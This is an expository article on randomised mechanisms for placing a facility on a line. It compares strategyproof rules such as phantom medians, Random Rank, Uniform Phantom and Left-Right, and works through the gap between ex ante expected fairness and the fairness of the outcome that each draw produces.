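# Ex post and expected fairness in randomised mechanisms

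## One facility, many people, and why lots are drawn

A randomised mechanism turns people's reports about what they want into a lottery over outcomes, and a draw from that lottery decides the outcome for everyone. Game theorists and social choice theorists (who study how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision) have designed many such mechanisms, and philosophers have long argued about when drawing lots is fair. Much of the difficulty comes from timing. One can judge a lottery ex ante, before the draw, by what each person can expect from it, or ex post, after the draw, by the outcome that came up. A lottery can give everyone a fair expectation and still produce a lopsided result on every draw.

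Ten people live on a road that runs from 0 to 1, six of them at 0 and four at 1, and the town can afford only one library. Each person's cost is the distance they travel to it. The town could build at 0.4, the average of the ten positions, or it could draw lots, building at 0 with probability 0.6 and at 1 with probability 0.4.

| | Cost to each person at 0 | Cost to each person at 1 | Total cost | Largest cost |
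|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Draw lands on 0 (probability 0.6) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Draw lands on 1 (probability 0.4) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Lottery, averaged over draws | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 1 |

Before the draw, nobody who cares only about expected distance has a reason to prefer either the point or the lottery. Both also give the two groups the same total expected distance, since six people at 0.4 and four people at 0.6 each add up to 2.4. After the draw, one group has a library next to it and the other has to travel the whole road. It was certain in advance that one group would be unlucky, but not which one.

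A guarantee "after the draw" can mean two things. An every-draw guarantee is a bound that holds for each outcome the lottery can select. For example, "nobody travels further than 0.6" is true of the library at 0.4 but false of the lottery. A bound on the expected realised cost is weaker. This cost is the largest cost anyone bears in each draw, averaged over the draws, so it can be low even if a few draws are bad. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, use "ex-post" for an average of this kind and note that it differs from a requirement on every outcome.

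### The model

In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz place n people on a line, with person i at point xᵢ. A mechanism, or rule, takes the list of reported positions and returns a point y for the facility. Person i's cost is the distance |y − xᵢ|. A randomised mechanism returns a probability distribution over points, and a person's cost is then their expected distance from the facility.

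There are two common ways to combine the costs. The social cost is the sum over everybody, and the median position minimises it, because moving away from the median means moving away from at least half of the people. The maximum cost is the cost to the person farthest from the facility, and the midpoint between the leftmost and rightmost person minimises it. On the ten-person road, the median is 0, with a social cost of 4, and the midpoint is 0.5, with a maximum cost of 0.5. The average, 0.4, minimises neither, but it is appealing because it splits the total cost evenly between the two groups.

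The road can stand for other things. In *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) it is a highway that needs distribution centres. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, list the left-right position of a political project, the level of spending on a public good and the temperature of a room. Procaccia and Tennenholtz also suggest a national income tax rate between 0% and 50%. If six people want no income tax and four want 50%, then the point 0.4 is a rate of 20%. The arithmetic is the same, but the lottery seems much stranger when it is a draw between no tax and a 50% tax.

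### Why people might misreport, and a rule that gives them no reason to

The town has to ask people where they live, or what tax rate they want, and they may not answer honestly. A rule is truthful (strategyproof in much of the literature) if nobody can lower their own cost by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Placing the library at the average is not truthful. Nobody on the original road has room to exaggerate, because everyone lives at one end or the other, so suppose that the four people at 1 live at 0.6 instead. The average is now 0.24. If one of the four claims to live at 1, the average moves to 0.28, which is closer to their real home. If all four make the same claim, the library moves to 0.4.

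Taking the midpoint is worse, since one person can move it a long way. With honest reports, the midpoint is 0.3. If a person at 0.6 claims to live at 1, it moves to 0.5, and their distance from it falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Procaccia and Tennenholtz give a more extreme example on a line without ends, where two people live at 0 and 1. If the second person reports 2, the midpoint moves to 1, the second person's home.

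Money would solve this problem. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that people have no reason to lie under the midpoint rule if each person pays the distance by which their own report shifts the midpoint, because the payment cancels any gain from lying. But towns do not usually charge residents for their influence on where a library goes, and such payments are often illegal or offensive in political decisions, so researchers are interested in rules that work without them.

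Choosing the median report is truthful. Someone who lives to the right of the median cannot bring it closer by misreporting. Reporting another position to the right leaves it in place, and reporting a position to the left either leaves it in place or moves it left, away from them. The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone who lives to the left, and someone who lives exactly at the median already has a cost of zero. (With an even number of people there are two middle reports, and Procaccia and Tennenholtz take the left one.) By the same argument, a rule that always picks the leftmost report, or the report at any other fixed rank, is also truthful, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes.

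On the ten-person road, the median puts the library at 0, so the four people at 1 travel the whole way. It would also put the library at 0 if the split were nine to one.

### Phantom rules

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, implies that if there are at least three alternatives, any of them can win, and people may rank them in any order, then the only truthful rule without lotteries is dictatorship, in which one named person decides. The theorem does not apply to placing a facility on a line, because preferences there are single-peaked. Each person has one best point and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. In the simplest case, people rank points by distance alone.

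In 1980, Hervé Moulin described all the truthful rules for preferences like these that look only at people's best points and are anonymous, meaning that it makes no difference who submitted which report. Weymark (2011) restates the result in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*. Such a rule is truthful for all single-peaked preferences exactly when there are n + 1 fixed points such that the rule always returns the median of the n reports and those fixed points. The fixed points are called phantoms because they act like ballots from voters who do not exist.

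If the rule must also be efficient, so that no other location would help someone without hurting anyone, then one phantom sits at each end of the line. These two cancel out and leave n − 1. For the ten people on the road that means nine phantoms, nineteen numbers in all, and the library at the tenth from the left. Where the phantoms stand makes all the difference:

- With five phantoms at 0 and four at 1, the rule is the ordinary median, and the library goes to 0.
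- With all nine at 0.5, the library goes to 0.5 whenever people live on both sides of that point, and otherwise to the person nearest to it. Here it goes to 0.5.
- With phantoms at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the library goes to 0.4.

Evenly spaced phantoms reproduce the average on the ten-person road without a lottery. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) proved in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that this is the only truthful rule that is proportional, meaning it returns the average when everyone stands at one end or the other. When people stand elsewhere, its result can differ from the average. With six people at 0 and four at 0.6, it puts the library at 0.4, although the average is 0.24.

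Massó and Moreno de Barreda showed that when costs are exactly distances, some rules with jumps are truthful in addition to those Moulin described. One example is to build at 0 if the median report is 0.5 or less and at 1 otherwise. A person at 0.5 is equally far from both ends, so they gain nothing by changing the result. Rules like this matter when only some sites are available, but they are not efficient on the whole line. If efficiency is required, only the phantom rules remain.

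### Two kinds of truthfulness for lotteries

A rule that involves chance can be truthful in two senses, and *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) defines both for facility location. A rule is truthful in expectation if nobody can lower their expected distance by misreporting. It is universally truthful if it is a lottery over deterministic truthful rules, so that nobody could gain by lying even if they knew the result of the draw. Random Rank, which draws a rank from 1 to n and builds the facility at the reported location with that rank, is universally truthful, and on the ten-person road it produces the 0.6 to 0.4 lottery.

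A rule from Procaccia and Tennenholtz shows the difference. It builds at the leftmost or rightmost report, each with probability 1/4, and at their midpoint with probability 1/2. Suppose again that six people are at 0 and four are at 0.6. If everyone is honest, a person at 0.6 is 0.6 from the leftmost report, 0 from the rightmost and 0.3 from the midpoint, for an expected distance of 0.30. If that person reports 0.8 instead, the rightmost report moves to 0.8 and the midpoint to 0.4, so the distances become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The expected distance is still 0.30, because the midpoint is 0.1 closer but the rightmost report is 0.2 further away and half as likely to be chosen. The rule is truthful in expectation, but someone who knew that the midpoint would be chosen would lie.

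This balance depends on people caring only about expected distance. Suppose instead that hardship grows with the square of the distance. The honest report then gives an expected hardship of 0.135 and the lie gives 0.12, so the person does better by lying. Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, describe this dependence on risk neutrality as the standard criticism of truthfulness in expectation. They answer it for auctions by having the auctioneer adjust each bidder's payment to cancel the effect of the random draw. A town that places a library without payments cannot do this, so the criticism still applies there.

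### Reasons for drawing lots

The oldest reason for drawing lots is to treat people equally when the thing at stake cannot be divided. Suppose that a library can be built only at 0 or 1 on a road, and that five people live at each end. Any rule that doesn't use chance must favour one end, though the groups differ only in where they live. A coin toss gives both groups an equal chance. Budish, Che and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, call randomisation commonplace in everyday allocation, and their applications include school places, housing and university courses. If six people live at one end and four at the other, a majority vote always sends the library to the six, whereas a lottery weighted by group size gives the four a 40% chance. It is harder to say how much that chance is worth to them if they lose.

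Truthful reporting gives another reason to draw lots, and it applies even when every point on the road is for sale. In *Random Rank*, Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2022) define Strong Proportionality, which requires the facility to go at the average of people's positions whenever they occupy at most two points, wherever those points are. They proved that no truthful rule without chance can meet this requirement. The evenly spaced phantoms, for example, put the facility at 0.4 when the average was 0.24. A truthful lottery can meet the requirement in expectation. Each person's expected distance from the facility is then no more than it would be if the facility were at the average, although no individual draw has to land near the average.

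The last reason to draw lots is that it improves the worst case, at least on average. Computer scientists measure a rule by its approximation ratio, the worst-case ratio between the rule's cost and the lowest possible cost. For the maximum cost, Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no truthful rule that doesn't use chance has a ratio below 2. The nine phantoms at 0.5 give the lowest possible maximum cost on the ten-person road, but if the four people at 1 lived at 0.5 instead, the library would still be at 0.5 and the people at 0 would travel 0.5, twice the necessary 0.25. The lottery over the two ends and the midpoint lowers the ratio to 3/2, and they also proved that no lottery that is truthful in expectation can do better.

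This gain requires the weaker form of truthfulness. Barak and Talgam-Cohen report that universally truthful rules cannot get meaningfully below 2. Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009), in *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, found a similar gap in a type of auction for identical items. Among mechanisms that run in a reasonable time, universally truthful ones cannot beat a ratio of 2, while those truthful in expectation can come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

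The 3/2 ratio is also an average over draws. On the ten-person road, the mechanism picks the midpoint half the time, and the longest trip is then 0.5. The other half of the time it picks one of the ends, and somebody travels the whole road, a distance of 1. The longest trip therefore averages 0.75, which is 3/2 times the best possible.

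## Proportional on average: the Random Rank rule

On the ten-person road, Random Rank gives each group a chance of having the library next door equal to its share of the population, wherever the two groups live. No other universally truthful rule that does not depend on people's names can do this for two groups. But the proportionality holds only before the draw, and on this road the library never ends up near the average location.

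### Two versions of proportionality

The idea of proportionality used here comes from *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019), which studies how a city could combine its residents' proposals for dividing a sum of money. Suppose a hundred residents want to spend everything on one project and ninety-nine want to spend everything on another. The division that minimises total disagreement gives the whole budget to the more popular project, although an almost equal split seems closer to a consensus. The paper therefore defines a condition called Proportionality. If each voter wants the whole budget to go to a single project, each project must receive a share equal to its share of the voters. For example, if six voters favour one project, three another and one a third, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

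With only two projects, a division of the budget is a point between 0 and 1, so the same condition applies to a library on a road. Suppose that everyone lives at 0 or 1, and let S be the group at one of the ends, with |S| members. Proportionality requires that

distance from each member of S to the facility ≤ (n − |S|) / n.

On the ten-person road, the six people at 0 may travel at most 0.4 and the four people at 1 may travel at most 0.6. Only the point 0.4 satisfies both limits. For any two group sizes, the limits add up to the length of the road, so only the average position satisfies both.

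Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, give a reason, based on public spending, why a group's size should entitle it to a share of the road. Suppose n residents have each paid 1/n of a budget and must decide how much of it to spend now and how much to save. If the group decides to spend everything, a resident who wanted to spend nothing could withdraw their 1/n and save it. Likewise, |S| residents who agree could withdraw |S|/n of the money. The argument works less well for a library, because four residents out of ten cannot take 40% of it and build that part at their end of the road.

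Freeman and colleagues call Proportionality "fairly weak" because it applies to so few cases. If the four people at 1 moved to 0.99, it would no longer require anything. Strong Proportionality replaces the ends of the road with any two points α and β, where α is the smaller:

distance from each member of S to the facility ≤ (n − |S|) / n × (β − α).

By the same arithmetic, only the average satisfies both limits. With six people at 0 and four at 0.6, the average is 0.24. The six travel 0.24 each and the four travel 0.36 each, so each group travels 1.44 in total.

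The strong version also does not refer to the ends of the road, which matters when a scale has no natural ends. A share of a budget must lie between 0 and 100%, but the upper limit on a tax rate or a thermostat is partly chosen. It would be odd if a compromise between 18 and 21 degrees depended on the boiler's maximum temperature.

### Why a truthful rule needs chance

Aziz and colleagues need only two people to prove that no truthful deterministic rule can satisfy Strong Proportionality. If one person lives at 0 and the other at 0.5, Strong Proportionality requires the facility to go at 0.25. If they live at 0 and 1, it must go at 0.5. So in the first case, the person at 0.5 can claim to live at 1 and move the facility from 0.25 to their own location.

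The same lie works in larger groups. If nine people live at 0 and one lives at 0.5, the facility goes at 0.05, but if the lone person claims to live at 1, it goes at 0.1. This brings the facility only slightly closer to them, but a truthful rule can't allow any gain from lying.

A lottery does not help if every draw must equal the average, because it then has only one possible result on each of these roads. The lie would bring the same gain as before, even if the rule only had to be truthful in expectation.

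*Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* uses the same pair of roads to prove a similar result about the Gini index, a common measure of inequality that equals zero when everyone fares equally well. For two people, the index is zero at the midpoint and positive everywhere else, and any positive index exceeds every multiple of zero. No truthful rule can therefore stay within a fixed ratio of the lowest possible index. According to the paper, this also holds for lotteries, which is right if one calculates the index after each draw. If one calculated it from expected distances instead, a fair coin toss between the two homes would give an index of zero, since each person expects to travel half the distance between them.

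### How Random Rank works

Random Rank draws one of the n ranks uniformly at random, and building at the report with any given rank is a phantom rule. The rule that builds at the kth report from the left has n − k phantoms at 0 and k − 1 at 1. For example, if ten people report and the draw is 7, three phantoms are at 0 and six are at 1. The median of the nineteen numbers is the tenth from the left, which is the seventh report.

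Besides being universally truthful, Random Rank is universally anonymous, meaning it is a lottery over rules that each ignore who submitted which report.

It is easy to check that Random Rank is strongly proportional in expectation. Suppose that everyone lives at α or β. The drawn rank belongs to someone at β with a probability equal to the share of people who live there. A person at α travels the whole gap in that case and nothing otherwise, so their expected distance is

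(number of people at β) / n × (β − α).

This is exactly the limit that Strong Proportionality sets for them, and the same calculation applies to the people at β. If six people are at 0 and four are at 0.6, someone at 0 has a 40% chance of travelling 0.6, which gives an expected distance of 0.24. Someone at 0.6 has a 60% chance of travelling 0.6, which gives an expected distance of 0.36.

Aziz and colleagues also prove a version for people who live near each other but not at the same point. Let R be the distance between the leftmost and rightmost person in the population, and let r be the same distance within a group S. Then each member of S expects to travel at most R × (n − |S|) / n + r. This holds because the draw picks a member of S with probability |S|/n, in which case nobody in S travels more than r, and otherwise nobody travels more than R. The limit is much more informative for a tight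 cluster than for a group spread along the road.

### Why no other rule will do

The main theorem of *Random Rank* is that the Random Rank rule is the only rule that is universally truthful, universally anonymous and strongly proportional in expectation. The proof also shows why the extreme outcomes occur.

Any rule with all three properties amounts to drawing positions for n − 1 phantoms at random and then taking the median of the phantoms and the reports. If everybody lives at the same point, each person's expected distance must be zero, so every draw must put the facility at that point. Border and Jordan proved in 1983 that a deterministic truthful rule is efficient if it always builds where everyone agrees. Each draw is therefore efficient, which leaves only the phantom rules with n − 1 phantoms. Aziz and colleagues reach the same result by starting with n + 1 phantoms and showing that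 two of them must be at the ends.

Now take ten people, six at α and four at β. The position Y of the fourth phantom from the left determines where the facility goes. If Y lies between the two groups, it has six people and three phantoms to its left, so it is the tenth of the nineteen numbers and the facility goes there. If Y lies to the left of both groups, the facility goes to α, and if it lies to the right of both, the facility goes to β.

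Strong Proportionality has to hold for every choice of α and β, including pairs that are very close together. Consider two such pairs:

- Six people live at 0.01 and four at 0.02. Whenever Y is 0.02 or more, the six travel the whole gap. They may expect to travel at most 0.4 of it, so Y is 0.02 or more with probability at most 0.4.
- Six people live at 0.98 and four at 0.99. Whenever Y is 0.98 or less, the four travel the whole gap. They may expect to travel at most 0.6 of it, so Y is 0.98 or less with probability at most 0.6. It is therefore above 0.98 with probability at least 0.4.

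Together, these facts mean that Y is above 0.98 with probability at least 0.4, and at or above 0.02 with probability at most 0.4. So Y has zero probability of falling between 0.02 and 0.98. Repeating the argument with pairs closer to 0 and 1 shows that Y is 1 with probability exactly 0.4 and 0 with probability exactly 0.6.

By the same reasoning, with n people the ith phantom from the left is at 1 with probability i/n and at 0 with probability (n − i)/n. Every phantom is at 0 or 1, so the median is always somebody's report. It is the kth report from the left when exactly n − k phantoms are at 0. At least n − k phantoms are at 0 with probability k/n, and at least n − k + 1 are with probability (k − 1)/n. The kth report is therefore chosen with probability k/n − (k − 1)/n = 1/n for every k, which is the definition of Random Rank.

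A phantom in the middle of the road can divide the gap between two groups only if they live on either side of it. If both groups live to its left, the facility goes to the group on the right. To give two groups that live close together proportional chances wherever they are on the road, the phantom must be to the left of both on some draws and to the right of both on others. Only phantoms at the ends of the road meet this condition for every pair of locations.

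Ordinary Proportionality is much less restrictive. Aziz and colleagues show this with the Random Phantom rule, which draws the n − 1 phantoms independently and uniformly from the whole road. It is universally truthful and universally anonymous, and it satisfies ordinary Proportionality in expectation, which requires only that the ith phantom be at i/n on average. On the ten-person road, it puts the library between 0.2 and 0.6 about four times in five. But if the four people at 1 live at 0.6 instead, the library's average location is about 0.39, whereas Strong Proportionality requires 0.24. So universal truthfulness does not force the library to the ends by itself, but it does when the rule must also be proportional between any two points on the road.

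### Drawing a rank and drawing a name

Random dictatorship picks a person at random and puts the facility at the position that person reported. For any set of reports, this gives the same lottery as Random Rank, because both rules choose each report with probability 1/n. It is universally truthful and strongly proportional in expectation. Aziz and colleagues exclude it from the theorem only because each rule in its lottery always uses the same person's report, so it is anonymous in expectation but not universally.

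The difference matters if people learn the result of the draw early. If the town announces that resident number 7 will decide, everyone would like to be that resident, who can put the library anywhere on the road. If it announces that the seventh report from the left will decide, nobody gains by swapping numbers with anyone else, and a single report can move the seventh position only within the gap between two of the other reports. But if ten people live at the two ends of a road and report honestly, the losing group ends up equally far from the library under either procedure, so it would have little reason to care which one the town had used.

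### What an expected distance leaves out

Such a one-sided lottery satisfies a condition that was supposed to be about compromise because, when everyone lives at 0 or 1, their expected travel distances depend only on the library's average location. Suppose the lottery puts the library at a random point Y between 0 and 1, with average m. A person at 0 travels Y and so expects to travel m, while a person at 1 travels 1 − Y and expects to travel 1 − m.

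For example, take three ways of choosing a location whose average is 0.4:

| Lottery | Expected distance from 0 | Expected distance from 1 | Longest trip | Variance of the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always build at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 or 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Build at 0 (60%) or 1 (40%) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.24 |

A condition on the expected distances of people at the ends cannot distinguish between these lotteries. Strong Proportionality in expectation works the same way for groups at any two points α and β. The two groups' limits on expected distance add up to β − α, and the facility's distances from α and β add up to more than that if it lies outside the interval between them. So every draw must land between α and β, inclusive, and the average location must be the average of people's positions. Any lottery that meets both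 requirements satisfies Strong Proportionality in expectation.

Random Rank is the most spread-out lottery that does them. The variance of Y is the average of Y² minus m². Since Y is between 0 and 1, Y² is never larger than Y, so the average of Y² is at most m. The variance is therefore at most

m − m² = m(1 − m).

The variance reaches this limit only if Y² always equals Y, meaning that every draw lands on 0 or 1. For two groups at α and β, the limit is (m − α)(β − m), and a lottery reaches it only if it always builds at one group or the other. Variance is just one measure of how risky a single draw is, but by this measure no lottery with the same average that stays between the two groups is riskier than Random Rank. For example, Barak and Talgam-Cohen point out that with two people at opposite ends, random dictatorship makes the largest expected distance as small as possible, although one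 of the two always travels the whole way.

All this depends on nobody living in the middle. Someone at 0.4 would travel nowhere if the library were always at 0.4, but would expect to travel 0.48 under the lottery between the two ends. Moving the library in either direction takes it further from them, whereas for a person at the end of the road, a closer draw can offset a more distant one. A spread-out lottery therefore increases the expected distance for people who live between the possible locations.

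### Three groups of people

Random Rank is equally likely to pick any report, so the library's location has the same distribution as the reports. How extreme the draws are therefore depends on how people are spread along the road. The last column of the table below gives the largest possible variance for a lottery that has the same average and only picks locations between the outermost homes.

| Where people live | Average | Where Random Rank builds | Variance | Largest possible variance |
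|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 0, four at 1 | 0.4 | 0 (60%) or 1 (40%) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Two at 0, one at 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 (2/3) or 1/3 (1/3) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Ten, evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.5 | Each home (10%) | 0.083 | 0.203 |

The three-person group is an example from *Random Rank*. Strong Proportionality requires a facility at 1/9, where the two people at 0 would each travel 1/9 and the lone person 2/9. Random Rank matches these distances in expectation, but in each draw either the lone person travels 1/3 or the two others do. Aziz and colleagues call both results unfair to the group without the facility. The variance is much smaller than on the ten-person road, but only because everyone lives closer together. One group still travels the full distance between the groups in every draw.

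The ten evenly spaced people live at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Random Rank has a 20% chance of picking one of the two outermost homes and a 60% chance of picking one of the six homes from 0.25 to 0.75. The longest trip averages 0.7, while the best possible location would make it 0.45. This is still not a good result for the person who lives furthest away, but it is much better than on the ten-person road, where every draw makes the longest trip twice as long as it needs to be.

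Random Rank also increases this group's expected total travel, from 2.5 with the library at 0.5 to 3.3. The two people at the ends expect to travel 0.45 either way, so the extra distance falls on those who live between them. On the ten-person road, the total was 4.8 with or without the lottery because nobody lived in between.

A bad draw is possible even when the population isn't polarised. If nine people live at 0.5 and one lives at 1, there is a 10% chance that the library goes to 1 and the nine each travel half the length of the road. Polarisation makes bad draws more common, and with two distant groups every draw is bad for somebody.

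### The Uniform Phantom rule

The rule with evenly spaced phantoms, which reproduced the average on the ten-person road, is called the Uniform Phantom rule. For n people, the phantoms are at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. These positions follow from ordinary Proportionality. If i people live at 1 and the others live at 0, any phantom rule puts the facility at the ith phantom, and Proportionality requires it to be at i/n. Jennings and colleagues proved that no other truthful rule is proportional when people may have any single-peaked preferences. Aziz and colleagues proved in 2021 that the same holds when people care only about distance, provided that the rule is also unanimous, meaning that it builds where everyone agrees. They did not need to assume that the rule ignores names. The journal version, *Proportionality-based fairness and strategyproofness in the facility location problem*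 (2025), keeps this result.

The Uniform Phantom rule usually builds near the average. Freeman and colleagues cite a proof that no other placement of phantoms keeps the result closer to the average in the worst case. In an example from the 2021 paper, four people live at 0, one at 0.8 and one at 1. The average is 0.3, the median is 0 and the midpoint is 0.5. Uniform Phantom builds at 1/3, while Random Rank would build at 0 two-thirds of the time and at 0.8 or 1 otherwise.

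It also guarantees that if |S| people live at the same point, none of them travels more than 1 − |S|/n, whatever the random draw. On the ten-person road, the six people at 0 therefore travel at most 0.4, whereas under Random Rank they travel the whole road 40% of the time.

The guarantee is much less useful to groups that live close to each other. With two people at 0 and one at 1/3, the phantoms are at 1/3 and 2/3, and the median of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/3. The facility is therefore placed at the lone person's location, and the other two travel 1/3 each. This satisfies the guarantee, which allows a group of two out of three to travel up to 1/3 each, but here 1/3 is the whole distance between the groups.

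A proportional rule lets one person beat two because of the lie used in the two-person proof. If the lone person lived at 1, Proportionality would put the facility at 1/3. A person who lives at 1/3 could therefore claim to live at 1 and get the facility at their own location, so a truthful rule must put it there when they report 1/3. The length of the road also matters. If it ended at 1/3, the phantoms would be at 1/9 and 2/9, and the facility would go at 1/9, where Strong Proportionality requires it. Extending the road to 1 moves the facility to the lone person, even though nobody lives on the added stretch.

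Another of the 2021 results connects this rule to the plain average. Suppose the town builds at the average of the reports, and everyone exaggerates to their own advantage until nobody can gain by changing their report. The facility then ends up where the Uniform Phantom rule would have put it with honest reports. The four people at 0.6 exaggerated in this way when they all claimed to live at 1 and moved the average to 0.4.

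So a rule without chance can be just as one-sided as a lottery. Random Rank is better here for the two people at 0. They expect to travel 1/9 under it instead of 1/3, and even on a bad draw they travel no farther than they always do under the Uniform Phantom rule. The lone person prefers the Uniform Phantom rule. On the ten-person road, people who care only about expected distance are indifferent between the two rules, and the advantage of the Uniform Phantom rule is that it never makes anyone travel the whole way.

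Aziz and colleagues list as a possible drawback of Random Rank that it "does not have good ex-post fairness guarantees". In the published version, they call the lack of a guarantee for each draw "unavoidable", because no deterministic truthful rule is strongly proportional. The two-person example shows that a truthful lottery can't land on the average every time, but not that it must always land on one of the groups, which follows only if the rule also has to be universally truthful. Aziz and colleagues show that if truthfulness in expectation is enough, a town can build at the average with probability one half and use Random Rank otherwise.

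## The largest expected cost and the expected largest cost

Strong Proportionality limits how far each group can expect to travel, whereas the maximum cost is the distance travelled by whoever lives farthest from the facility. A lottery has two versions of this cost. The largest expected cost averages each person's distance over the draws and then takes the maximum, while the expected largest cost takes the maximum in each draw and then averages. The same lottery can achieve the lowest possible value on one measure and twice the lowest possible value on the other.

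### Two orders of averaging

Let Y be the random location of the facility and xᵢ the home of person i. The two quantities are:

- largest expected cost = maxᵢ E[|Y − xᵢ|]
- expected realised cost = E[maxᵢ |Y − xᵢ|]

The largest expected cost is the highest of the individual average distances, where each person's distance is averaged over the draws. The expected realised cost is the average, over the draws, of the distance the farthest person has to travel in each draw. For Random Rank on the ten-person road, the largest expected cost is 0.6 and the expected realised cost is 1.

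The expected realised cost is never the smaller of the two. In any draw, the longest trip is at least as long as person i's trip. Averaging over the draws preserves this, so

E[maxⱼ |Y − xⱼ|] ≥ E[|Y − xᵢ|].

This holds for every person i, including the one with the highest expected distance, which proves the claim. The claim is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values, because the largest of several numbers is a convex function of them. The two costs are equal only if one particular person is among the farthest in every draw, as happens with any rule that does not use chance.

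The expected total cost is the same whether we add up the costs before or after taking expectations, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved a related result about rules for choosing how well off each person will be. If such a rule satisfies a linearity condition and always makes someone better off when this harms no one else, it must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the sum of people's utilities. The maximum is not linear, so a town that wants to protect its worst-off resident has to decide whether it means the resident who is worst off before the draw or after it.

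Barak and Talgam-Cohen call the largest expected cost "ex-ante" and the expected realised cost "ex-post". Welfare economists use the terms similarly. Mongin and Pivato (2018), for example, apply them to people's preferences before and after uncertainty is resolved. But in the literature on fair division, which studies how to share out goods, an ex post guarantee must hold in every outcome the lottery can select. Aziz and colleagues were referring to individual draws when they wrote that Random Rank lacks good ex post guarantees.

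The two meanings of "ex post" can give different ratios for the same rule. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery over the two ends and the midpoint has an "ex-post" ratio of 3/2 in the facility-location papers, but it guarantees only a ratio of 2 in the fair-division sense.

### The Left-Right rule

The simplest rule under which the two costs differ is what Barak and Talgam-Cohen call Left-Right. It uses a fair coin toss to choose whether to build at the leftmost or the rightmost report. On the ten-person road, it is equally likely to build at 0 or 1, although six people live at one end and four at the other.

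The rule is truthful whichever way the coin falls, for much the same reason as the median. If the coin picks the leftmost report, the person who made it has the facility at their home, and anyone else who lies can only leave the facility in place or move it further left, away from their own home. The same holds in reverse for the rightmost report. Barak and Talgam-Cohen claim only that the rule is truthful in expectation, but their proof treats each endpoint separately, so it also shows that Left-Right is universally truthful.

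Now let L and R be the leftmost and rightmost homes. A person at x expects to travel

½(x − L) + ½(R − x) = ½(R − L).

The x cancels out, so everyone expects to travel the same distance, (R − L)/2. No location or lottery can make the largest expected cost smaller. The distances from L and R to any point add up to at least R − L, so the expected distances for the people at L and R do too, and at least one of them must expect to travel (R − L)/2 or more. Left-Right therefore has a ratio of exactly 1.

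Random Rank does worse by this standard. On the ten-person road, its largest expected cost is 0.6 rather than 0.5, a ratio of 1.2. If nine people live at 0 and one at 1, the lone person's expected cost is 0.9 and the ratio is 1.8. Left-Right lowers that person's expected cost to 0.5, but only by giving them the same chance as the other nine together, so it isn't proportional.

Whichever outermost home the coin picks, the person at the other one travels the full distance R − L, and no location between the two homes would make anyone travel farther. The midpoint would halve the longest trip. The largest cost is therefore twice the minimum in every draw, so the expected largest cost is also twice the minimum.

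That is no better than choosing one resident in advance and building at their home. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) proves that such a dictatorship has a ratio of at most 2. The dictator and any other resident each live within the optimal maximum cost of the best location, so they are at most twice that cost apart. Dictatorship can also do much better than 2, which Left-Right never does. With ten people evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95, the longest trip is 0.5 under a dictator at 0.45 and always 0.9 under Left-Right.

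Left-Right's ratio drops from 2 to 1 only because the cost is calculated differently, and the library still goes to one end of the road or the other. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* proves that no universally truthful rule can have a ratio below 2 for the expected realised cost, and this includes Left-Right.

A ratio of 1 also does not make Left-Right as good as building at the midpoint. As with Random Rank, the lottery costs the people who live between the ends extra distance. With the ten evenly spaced people, the expected total is 4.5 under Left-Right, against 3.3 under Random Rank and 2.5 at the midpoint. A measure that looks only at the worst-off person does not register the difference. (Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery also has a ratio of 1 for the largest expected cost.)

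### Random corners in the plane

In the plane, each person's cost is their straight-line distance from the facility. Placing the facility at the centre of the smallest circle that contains everyone's home minimises the maximum cost. Dictatorship still has a ratio of 2.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen extend Left-Right to the plane with a rule they call Random-Corner. It takes the smallest rectangle that contains all the reports, with sides running north–south and east–west, and places the facility at one of the four corners, each with probability 1/4, so the facility may end up where nobody lives.

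Each corner combines the westernmost or easternmost coordinate with the southernmost or northernmost one. The argument for Left-Right applies to each coordinate separately, so a lie can never bring a given corner closer to the liar along either axis. Random-Corner is therefore truthful whichever corner it chooses.

In the worst case for the largest expected cost, four people live at the compass points of a circle with radius 1. The best location is the centre, where everyone travels 1. The rectangle is a square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A person at (1, 0) is 1 away from the two eastern corners and √5 away from the two western ones, so their expected distance is

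(1 + 1 + √5 + √5) / 4 = (1 + √5) / 2 ≈ 1.618.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that no arrangement of people gives a higher ratio. Any rectangle around people who live inside a circle fits in the square around that circle. Moving the rectangle's corners out to the square's corners only takes them farther from everyone. With the corners there, the worst places to live are the circle's north, south, east and west points.

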